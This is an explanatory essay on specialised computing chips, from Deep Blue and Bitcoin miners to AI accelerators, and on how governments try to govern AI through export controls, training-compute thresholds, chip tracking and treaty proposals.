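Deep Blue's 480 chips had one buyer, IBM, which wanted to beat Kasparov and had no use for more after the match. Thompson and Spanuth's thresholds help explain why nobody paid for a successor, though they do not apply directly to Deep Blue itself, because IBM was not trying to save money on computing. Hsu's consumer chip apparently never went on sale, and Hydra depended on a sponsor.

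Chess chips also lost part of their speed advantage while they were being designed. Hsu worked on the Deep Blue chip for three years. If CPUs double in speed every 18 months, a chip that would have been 100 times as fast as a CPU at the start of a three-year project is only 25 times as fast by the end.

The biggest problem for chess chips was that programmers kept finding better ways to play chess. Null-move pruning, late-move reductions and NNUE all changed what a strong program needed to compute, and a finished chip could not incorporate such changes. Thompson and Spanuth expect users whose calculations change rapidly to stay with general-purpose processors, because demand for any one specialised chip disappears too soon.

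### Bitcoin mining

The calculation in Bitcoin mining has stayed the same. Miners compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared record and are paid for each block they add. To win, a miner must find an input for which a fixed function called SHA-256 gives a sufficiently small output. The function's outputs look random, so miners search by trial and error, testing as many inputs in parallel as they have circuits for.

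The first Bitcoin miners used CPUs. They moved to GPUs, then to FPGAs, and soon afterwards to chips that can only mine. *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) compared these processors by attempts per second per square millimetre of chip. By this measure, the best mining chips were about 600,000 times as fast as an early CPU miner and about 600 times as fast as the first mining chips. The first mining chips must therefore have been about 1,000 times as fast as the CPU.

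A chess programmer can discard most of a program's method and still play chess, because the rules specify only the legal moves and what counts as winning. Bitcoin's rules specify the calculation itself, so a miner has to keep computing SHA-256. The largest improvement in the mining algorithm that Fuchs and Wentzlaff mention is a one-time gain of 20 percent. CPUs therefore could never catch up through software, and a mining chip becomes obsolete when someone builds a better one.

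Demand for Bitcoin mining chips was also far greater than for chess machines. By one estimate, Bitcoin miners were using electricity at a rate of 73 terawatt-hours a year in late 2018, more than Austria. Electricity had become the main cost of mining, so miners had a strong reason to replace their chips with more efficient ones.

### Limits to the gains from specialisation

Most of the 600-fold improvement among mining chips came from better transistors. To separate this from better design, Fuchs and Wentzlaff define a chip's specialisation return as

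specialisation return = total gain / gain expected from the transistors alone

The second figure comes from a model based on data sheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. For mining chips, transistors accounted for a factor of about 300 out of 600, which leaves a factor of only about 2 for design. Designers got nearly all the benefit of specialisation when they first moved to custom chips.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff found a similar pattern in other established uses. Over six years, GPU frame rates in video games rose four- to sixfold, but nearly all of the gain came from better transistors. Neural networks on FPGAs were an exception, with a specialisation return of up to 6, because researchers were still finding better ways to arrange the calculation. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected these gains to run out too as the field matured.

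They called the eventual limit the accelerator wall, and calculated where it would be if transistors stopped shrinking at 5 nanometres. Mining chips, for example, would become only 2 to 20 times as fast as they already were. Manufacturers have since gone below 5 nanometres, so the paper's limits are not final, but its account of past gains does not depend on them. After the initial gain from specialising, makers of specialised chips need the same manufacturing progress as CPU makers, and their lead grows only while they have access to factories at least as good as their rivals'.

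### Why AI suits accelerators

Like Bitcoin mining, AI has a large market, although its methods change quickly, as chess methods did. Thompson and Spanuth list four properties that make a task suitable for a specialised chip: many parts can run in parallel, the work is regular, it needs few memory accesses for each calculation, and it tolerates low precision. Large matrix multiplications have all four. Chess has them only in part, because alpha-beta search is hard to run in parallel.

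AI researchers also did not have to fund the development of the first suitable chips. Video games had already created a market for GPUs, and researchers adapted their programs to run on them. According to Nvidia, by 2017 a GPU could run the image-recognition network AlexNet more than 35 times as fast as a CPU. Google designed its first TPU only when it expected enough demand from its own services to justify a custom chip.

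Neural networks have continued to rely on matrix multiplication as their designs have changed. AlexNet and AlphaGo used convolutional networks, which combine each point of an image or board with its neighbours. Many translation programs used recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. Today's chatbots use transformers, which calculate how strongly each part of a text relates to the others. Most of the computation in all three is matrix multiplication, so the same programmable chip can run them.

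An accelerator can therefore benefit from new algorithms. KataGo learned Go on the same model of GPU as ELF OpenGo, with about a fiftieth of the computation. In the lifetime formula, a software advance shortens a chip's life only if the chip cannot run it, and GPUs and TPUs have so far been able to run nearly all the important advances in neural networks.

### The hardware lottery

Matrix multiplication may also have lasted because it suited the available hardware and software. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win for this reason even if it is no better than the alternatives. Ideas that run badly on existing machines look like failures, so researchers abandon them. Hooker expects specialised chips to worsen the problem by making unusual ideas harder to try.

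If so, the long success of matrix multiplication is weaker evidence that it is the best basis for AI. Researchers may have neglected better methods because GPUs could not run them quickly. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests text diffusion as an example. Text diffusion models generate a whole passage and refine it over several steps. They might turn out better than today's leading transformers but lack efficient hardware.

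*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence hardware. They help create a market for a new kind of chip if they write algorithms for it before it is widely available. NNUE, which Yu Nasu designed to suit the CPU, is a different counterexample from computer chess.

Even companies that want to replace the GPU face strong pressure to follow the leading method. Extropic makes chips whose circuits behave randomly, and until 2026 it had mainly published work on other kinds of models for them. Its *Z1T* (2026) introduced transformer-like models for the company's Z1 chip, on the grounds that transformers account for an enormous share of accelerators' work. Extropic reports that these models use less than a hundredth of a GPU's energy, but it still expects its hardware to lead eventually to a new kind of model.

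### The accelerator market in late 2026

Nvidia and AMD sell programmable GPUs, while Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium, which they use in their own data centres and also rent out. Thompson and Spanuth had noted that cloud companies could do this for customers who were each too small to order a chip.

Some customers are now very large. AMD has announced a partnership with Anthropic to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD GPUs. If each GPU needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 2 gigawatts would power around a million chips, or 12 times the 83,000 in Thompson and Spanuth's most demanding case for a 100-fold speed-up.

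With demand on this scale, companies can afford to build more specialized chips, especially for inference (running trained models). In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license inference technology from the chip company Groq for a reported $20 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Nvidia presented a chip based on that technology in March 2026.

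Etched, a start-up in San Jose, announced a chip called Sohu in 2024 that could run only transformers, and in return promised ten times the speed of Nvidia's next generation of GPUs. XPU.pub's *Etched Sohu Commits Transformers to Silicon* (2024) quotes the chief executive, Gavin Uberti, on the risk: "If transformers go away…we'll be hosed." Etched acknowledged in its launch statement that Sohu could not run convolutional or recurrent networks, or the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2.

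Two years later the company put less emphasis on this restriction. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) describes low-voltage circuits and fast shared memory for "frontier models" and does not mention transformers, though Converge Digest (2026) still calls the chips transformer-specific. Etched had received its first working silicon, signed contracts worth more than $1 billion and planned to ship its first racks that summer. SiliconANGLE's *Inference chip startup Etched launches with $800M in funding* (2026) reports that it had by then raised $800 million at a valuation of $5 billion. eWeek's *Etched's AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* notes that the company had not named a customer or released any independent benchmark results.

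Taalas, founded in Toronto in 2023, specialises even further by building the weights of a single model into the chip. Its first chip, HC1, runs Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion weights. Taalas reports a speed of 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for each user. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, found the public demonstration so fast that a video of it would have looked like a screenshot.

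Comparisons with other chips are less certain. Taalas claimed 73 times the speed of Nvidia's H200, but a GPU normally serves many users at once, so the difference in total output is probably much smaller. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* lists about 2,000 tokens per second for Cerebras, another maker of inference chips, which would make HC1 8.5 times as fast as Cerebras. HC1 stores each weight in only 3 or 6 bits, and the writer, a contractor for Taalas, says this low precision clearly harms the quality of the answers.

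In August 2026, AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval.

### Which of these repeat the chess chip's bet?

The main difference between these chips is how much of the task their designers have fixed:

| Chip | What the circuits fix | What would make it obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue's chess chip | the rules of chess, a list of features and part of the search | a better way to play chess |
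| Bitcoin miner | SHA-256 | a more efficient miner or a change in Bitcoin's rules |
| GPU, TPU or Trainium | fast matrix arithmetic | AI that does not depend on matrix multiplication, or a faster accelerator |
| Etched's 2024 design | the transformer | a better type of network |
| Taalas's HC1 | one trained model | a better model |

Deep Blue's chip depended on the rules of chess, which did not change, and on chess knowledge and search methods that soon became outdated. GPUs and TPUs depend on matrix multiplication, which is closer to the rules of chess because it has remained useful through several changes in AI. Etched's 2024 design also depended on the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Relying on the transformer has worked so far, but it is closer to relying on Deep Blue's search methods, because researchers are still looking for something better.

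Taalas has fixed even more in hardware than Hsu did. Hsu's team could change Deep Blue's 8,000 weights between games, while Taalas builds nearly all of Llama 3.1's 8 billion weights into the silicon. By the lifetime formula, an 8.5-fold speed lead would last almost five years against rivals that double their speed every 18 months, but the model is likely to become outdated much sooner. Llama 3.1 was already 19 months old when Taalas introduced HC1, which Willison took as a sign that new models take a long time to turn into chips.

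But Taalas has tried to make its chips easy to replace. According to SiliconANGLE, only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next, and the company says it can have a new design ready for manufacture in about two months. If it can do this for larger models, it will avoid the long redesigns that held back chess hardware. Its next chip is for models with about 20 billion weights, while the largest models Etched hopes to run have trillions.

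An outdated language model can also stay useful longer than an outdated chess machine. Chess machines were built to beat the best opponents, so a stronger rival removed most of the reason to own one. A company that uses a model to sort messages or answer simple questions may not need a better one for years, and would gain more from running the old one cheaply. AMD plans to combine Taalas's chips with its own programmable GPUs, which could run newer models in the same system.

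## How governments try to control AI through chips, 2022–2026

A few companies make nearly all the accelerators that train and run advanced AI, which gives governments something physical to regulate. Regulating AI by controlling or monitoring the chips it needs is called compute governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases the case for it on four properties of computing hardware.

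Governments can detect large-scale computing because it often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power. They can also stop someone from getting a chip much more easily than they can keep people away from an algorithm, a data set or a finished model. Computing power can also be measured, so companies can report it and inspectors can check the figures. A few companies dominate the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and Nvidia designs most of them.

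Sastry and colleagues argue that control over chips would let a government see who is developing advanced AI, influence which systems they build, and enforce its rules. This works only if dangerous AI needs many specialised chips. If one gaming computer were enough, there would be no large data centre to detect, and a government would have to regulate a product that millions of people own. Sastry and colleagues recommend against regulating small-scale computing.

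### US export controls and their measure of performance

US Customs impounded the chess computer Belle under export law in 1982. The present controls on AI chips date from October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, restricted sales of advanced computing chips and of items for supercomputers and chip factories, mainly to China. BIS revised the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

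The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation consists of one multiplication and one addition, as in the grid of Google's first TPU, and the formula multiplies by 2 to count them separately, as manufacturers' data sheets do. The bit length is that of the numbers multiplied. Multiplying by it cancels out the speed that a chip gains from lower precision, so 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's TPP differs between precisions, the highest counts.

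A TPP of 4,800 or more puts a chip in the most tightly controlled category. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU, can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

or more than three times the limit. The RTX 5090, the gaming card that TCEC installed for its chess tournaments, can do about 838 trillion. Its TPP is

838 × 8 = 6,704

which is also over the limit. These figures leave out the extra speed that Nvidia advertises for networks with many zeros, because the rule does not count it.

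Several of the chips that played or learned Go fall below the line:

| Chip | Operations per second | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU (2015) | 92 trillion | 8 | 736 |
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 125 trillion | 16 | 2,000 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090, gaming (2025) | 838 trillion | 8 | 6,704 |
| Nvidia H200 (2024) | 1,979 trillion | 8 | 15,832 |
| AMD MI325X (2024) | 2,615 trillion | 8 | 20,920 |

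The TPP limit has stayed at 4,800 since 2022 while gaming cards have become faster, and the fastest now exceed it. The rules treat gaming cards more leniently than data-centre chips. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres is exempt below 4,800, and above that the exporter may qualify for a licence exception. For China, Nvidia introduced a slower card, the RTX 5090 D, with a TPP of about 4,750.

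Data-centre chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 can also be controlled, depending on their performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. Those with a density of 5.92 or more fall into the top category. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres qualifies because its density is 6.7. The V100 has the same TPP, but its area is about 815 square millimetres, so its density is 2.5. BIS added this test in 2023 because a buyer can replace one large chip with several small, efficient ones.

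The definition covers FPGAs and custom chips as well as GPUs and TPUs, but it counts only multiply-accumulate operations. A chess chip like Deep Blue's, which worked mainly by looking up values and adding them, would have a TPP close to zero however well it played. The measure is therefore based on the assumption that dangerous AI will use neural networks.

BIS also requires chip factories to presume that any design above a certain level of technology is a controlled data-centre chip. A factory can overcome this presumption with a statement of the chip's performance from an approved designer, or by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, a limit 20,000 times the number in Deep Blue's chip.

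### Changes to the export rules in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and, for the first time, controlled the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

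In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to ship the H200 and comparable chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them (Federal Register, 2026). To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000, which is just above the MI325X's score, and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit matters because an accelerator can compute only as fast as its memory supplies data.

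The exporter also may not ship more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to US customers, or delay US orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of each shipment, and the buyer must screen its own remote customers. The presumption of refusal still applies to Chinese companies' data centres outside China. The rule allows some powerful chips into China but is meant to limit the country's total computing power relative to the United States.

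A data centre can also rent out its chips over the internet without shipping them. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power this way was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company barred from importing certain chips could therefore legally rent them in another country.

A new rule changed this on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. Data centres that share their workload as a unified whole count as one.

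The limit corresponds to

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

or about 1,790 RTX 5090s. The 2,000 V100s that trained ELF OpenGo had a combined TPP of 4 million, a third of the limit. The rule assumes that a smaller group of chips adds too little to a foreign company's AI development to be worth licensing. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The same rule formally withdrew most of the 2025 diffusion framework. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Some users with US headquarters are exempt.

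Evidence on how well the controls work is incomplete, and the share of chips that escapes them is unknown. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had entered China illegally in 2024. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to US chips. Lawmakers are also examining whether US officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The estimate and the open inquiries suggest that the number of chips escaping the controls is not negligible.

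Congress may soon override part of the January policy. The AI Overwatch Act would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one after the H200. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3 to attach the act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that defence bill, though it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

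### Training-compute thresholds

The European Union and California regulate developers instead of chip sales. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Its developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

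California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, including publishing a safety framework. The withdrawn US rule on model weights used the same threshold, as *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes.

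For a typical language model, a common estimate of training compute is

operations = 6 × weights × tokens

because each weight takes part in about six operations for each token in the training data. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on roughly 15 trillion tokens. The version with 8 billion weights, which Taalas built into its chip, took about 7 × 10^23 operations, far below both thresholds. The largest version has 405 billion weights and took about 4 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

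The number of chips this implies depends on how long the training lasts. Suppose that an H200 works at 40 percent of its 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second. In 100 days it does

0.4 × 989 × 10^12 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^21 operations

so a run of that length needs about 2,900 H200s to reach 10^25 operations and 29,000 to reach 10^26. The 758 chips allowed under the remote-access limit would need about 13 months to reach the European threshold and more than ten years to reach the Californian one.

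Neither law specifies the kind of chip, so a developer cannot avoid either one by using gaming cards. But both are based on the assumption that the most dangerous models are those trained with the most compute. Compute used to run a finished model for users does not count towards either threshold.

### Location checks and other functions in chips

An export licence covers the sale of a chip, but the chip may later move. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill's options include facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips.

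A trusted server can use the speed of light to work out how far away a chip could be. It sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, or 5 milliseconds each way, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer, so a fast reply can confirm that the chip is in an approved region, but a late reply does not prove that it has left.

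The chip industry disagrees about whether such tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

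The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 largely lets the Commerce Department choose the method and gives it up to a year to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that a year is too long. She also points out that the text calls only for "periodic" inspections, and argues that inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice, as they do at nuclear sites.

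The act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the defence bill in November, and the three that Scott approved in December are probably the same ones. As of December 5, 2026, the act had not become law. It provides for tracking only chips already subject to export controls, so gaming cards below the TPP limit would not be tracked.

Other proposals would use chips to monitor training itself. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips in large data centres occasionally save a copy of a network's weights. Inspectors would check a sample of chips and compare the saved weights with the developer's record of the training run. If a fraction f of all chips took part in a forbidden run and each had saved evidence of it, the chance of finding at least one of them by checking n chips at random would be

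1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of AI chips were used in a dangerous training run, inspecting 300 chips at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If only 0.01 percent were used, the chance would be 3 percent. Such inspections work best if a dangerous training run needs a substantial share of the world's AI chips.

### Treaty proposals

National rules do not bind developers in other countries, so some researchers have drafted treaties. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a global cap on training compute in 2023. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. No government has adopted either proposal.

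MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold, and monitor those above 10^22. At the rate in the earlier example, about 290 H200s could reach the banned level in 100 days. Many models released by 2025 took more compute than the ban would allow, but the draft would let people keep using them.

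To enforce these limits, the agreement would require registration of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, an older Nvidia chip with the same peak arithmetic speed as the H200. Owners would have to move these chips to facilities that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach 10^24. A small unregistered group of chips could therefore carry out a run that should have been monitored, but a banned run would be slow.

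Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and president, suggest an even lower limit in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Under their proposal, nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. They chose a low number because nobody knows how much computing power is safe, and they do not claim to know that nine GPUs would be dangerous.

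Limits as low as 16 H100s begin to affect consumer hardware. By total processing performance (TPP), 16 H100s equal about 38 RTX 5090s, which would fit in one room. MIRI's draft would restrict research into more efficient training as well as the chips, on the assumption that better algorithms could make its limits too high.

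## What the history of game machines implies for controlling AI through chips

Suppose that in 1997 a government had tried to control championship-level chess by licensing chess chips. The policy would have failed within nine years, since Deep Fritz beat the world champion in 2006 on a server that had none. Applied to AI, the same reasoning has four steps:

1. A new capability at first needs rare hardware.
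2. Better software reduces the computing it needs.
3. After some years, common devices are enough.
4. Control of the rare hardware then no longer controls the capability.

Even Deep Blue needed its 480 chess chips only because of the methods its team used in 1997. Hippke's experiments suggest that a PC of that time could have played at Kasparov's level with a program as good as Stockfish 8. A limit expressed in chips or operations therefore depends on an assumption about software.

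With current methods, the most capable general AI models need thousands of accelerators for training, but some narrower programs need far fewer. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that the protein-structure program AlphaFold took only about 10^20 operations to train. A single H200 could do that in about three days. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar programs could help someone develop a biological weapon. Limits on large computers would not keep such programs rare, so the rest of the argument concerns general models.

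### A fixed threshold and a falling requirement

California's SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly what an H200 can sustain, a run of that size takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 7,900 chip-years

or 7,900 chips working for a year. Now suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for the same performance to a third every year. Four years later, the run takes

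7,900 / 3^4 ≈ 98 chip-years

The model is as capable as before, but training it now takes only 1.2 × 10^24 operations, far below California's threshold. A company could train it in a year with 98 H200s, while the US rule on remote access applies only above about 758 H200s.

The cost falls even faster because chips also improve. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that GPUs used for machine learning double in performance per dollar about every two years, which is a fourfold gain over four years. Combined with the 81-fold gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost by a factor of 324. A run that cost $100 million would cost about $310,000 four years later.

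The result depends heavily on the yearly gain:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chip-years needed after four years | Time until one chip can do the run in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1,600 | 22 years |
| 2-fold | 500 | 13 years |
| 3-fold | 98 | 8 years |
| 10-fold | 0.8 | 4 years |

A government could lower the threshold every year to keep covering the same capability, but it would then have to regulate more and more developers. Even MIRI's proposed ban on runs above 10^24 operations would stop covering this capability after a little over four years of threefold annual gains.

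### How fast efficiency has improved

For language models, a newsletter article from the research group Epoch AI gives a best guess of a tenfold gain per year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. This includes improvements in training after the first, largest stage. Most published estimates for the first stage alone are between threefold and sixteenfold, with very wide margins.

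Some of the estimates come from fitting a line through models that reached the same level of capability with less and less compute. Each line is usually fitted to only a few models, and one such calculation gave an absurd gain of 30,000-fold per year. A direct comparison of GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, implies a more modest gain of two- to fivefold per year.

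Much of the improvement may come from better training data instead of better algorithms. One method, distillation, trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch's article gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, and took 3 percent as much compute to train, not counting the compute for BERT itself. Copying an existing capability through distillation therefore takes little compute, but someone with a large computer has to create the capability first. Stockfish similarly benefits from Leela's evaluations.

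DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, is a well-known case of efficiency under export controls. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that its final training run took 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, compared with 30.8 million hours on the more powerful H100 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek-V3 used about an eleventh of the chip time, but 2.8 million hours is still about 320 chip-years and excludes the experiments before the final run.

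### Gains that appear only at large scale

The yearly figures may not apply to small developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained language models with at most 29 million weights, removing or replacing one technique at a time. All the techniques together made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the techniques partly overlap, as null-move pruning and late-move reductions did in Hyatt's tests. Even with generous allowances for improvements they could not test, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at less than 100-fold for small training runs, compared with an earlier study's estimate of 22,000-fold.

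Most of the difference seems to come from the transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the run. When Gundlach and colleagues set a stricter standard of performance, which takes more compute to reach, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. Extrapolated to the large runs of 2023, the gains are

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

where 352 is the gain from the transformer, 3.7 the gain from a better balance between the size of the network and the amount of training data, and 2.6 the gain from everything else.

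A 100-fold gain in 11 years is only about 1.5-fold per year, the slowest rate in the table above. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger modern transformers appears to become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with the LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer. A fast historical trend therefore does not guarantee that anyone will soon train today's best models with much less compute.

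If the largest gains appear only in large runs, chip controls may also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers without large computers cannot discover or test them. Gundlach and colleagues draw this conclusion, as does Josephson. Josephson's team gained only 3.5-fold from three techniques on a small model but cites gains of 10- to 50-fold for the transformer at large scale. Josephson expects hardware controls to slow progress without stopping it.

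Both arguments rest on small experiments. Epoch's article points out that Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. The finding also gives governments some reason for concern, because a new method whose advantage grows with scale would save the most computation on the runs that the thresholds cover. The computation needed to match the results of a 10^26-operation run could then fall suddenly.

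### What a gaming computer can already run

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, such as the RTX 5090, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion weights, scored 74 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, close to the 75 percent that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December.

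The real delay is probably longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones by almost a factor of two. A similar correction would put the delay for gaming cards at one to two years. That is still much shorter than the delay in chess, where PC programs took nine years to repeat Deep Blue's victory over a world champion.

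Using a model is becoming cheaper in data centres too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. Competition and better chips account for part of the decline.

These results concern the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. A gaming card can run EXAONE 4.0, but LG trained it on far more hardware and then published the weights. Strong Go programs reached home computers in the same way, when players downloaded networks that others had trained on data-centre GPUs. Chip controls can affect who trains the next model, but they cannot remove copies of weights that people have already downloaded. If the leading developers stopped publishing weights, home users would have to wait for a leak or for training to become cheaper.

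Software also can't fully make up for a weak computer. As Hippke remarks in *Measuring hardware overhang*, no algorithm would let an Atari drive a car.

### A kind of AI that might need little compute

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects common devices to be enough for training as well. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that large language models will never become superintelligent and that a different kind of AI, closer to the human brain, eventually will. Byrnes thinks the human cortex learns language, science and business with a single, fairly uniform learning algorithm. He takes this as proof that a much better algorithm than today's exists, although nobody has found it. He guesses that a system as capable and fast as a human would need about one gaming GPU, even for training from scratch.

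If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could build such a system once the method became known. He thinks knowing where the giant data centres are and what they are running would then be only slightly useful to governments. Researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results would discover the method, and he considers regulation of that work too unlikely to be worth discussing. He also worries that these researchers can present their work as a safer alternative to language models and so win support from people who want to slow AI down.

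The brain shows that an efficient learning algorithm is possible, but not that researchers will find it soon or that it will run well on a GPU. Byrnes's estimate of one gaming card depends on his own view of what the brain computes. The history of computer chess gives some reason for caution. Human champions play well while examining very few positions, so an efficient method already existed, and the emulation camp of the 1970s wanted to copy it. The programs that won instead searched far more positions, and Stockfish still searches millions per move.

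One objection to Byrnes is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would have found it already. He replies that hard problems can stay unsolved for a long time despite large rewards. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still open when he wrote. Simple inventions, such as wheels on suitcases, can also come many years later than they could have. But he concedes that such late breakthroughs are rare in technologies with very large potential profits.

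### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI takes over AI research, efficiency could improve much faster than in the past. Better algorithms would allow more or cleverer AI researchers to run on the same chips, and these would find still better algorithms. A common model of this feedback assumes that

efficiency is proportional to (total research effort so far)^r

Doubling the total effort makes AI four times as efficient if r is 2, but only 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5. Without additional chips, progress accelerates if r is greater than 1 and otherwise gradually slows. Published estimates of r fall both above and below 1.

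Epoch AI's article argues that these estimates are too low in one respect and too high in another. They assume that efficiency triples each year, which is probably too slow, but they credit all of the gain to research, although some may have come from larger training runs. On balance, its author considers runaway progress less likely than he used to, but he still gives a probability of about 15 percent to something like a 100,000-fold gain in a single year. After such a gain, the run of 7,900 chip-years would take one H200 about a month.

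A shortage of training data could also hold back the feedback. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that such a shortage would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

Chip controls would still matter at first in such a scenario, because the companies with the most accelerators could run the most AI researchers. But the algorithms those researchers found would be software, which a thief or a departing employee could take to a company with far fewer chips.

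### The mass-produced GPU is the controlled item

Chess programs moved from special hardware to processors that anyone could buy, but in AI the mass-produced GPU is itself controlled. Because the US rules apply to every type of chip, a developer who replaced TPUs with GPUs, as Go programmers did, would still be subject to them.

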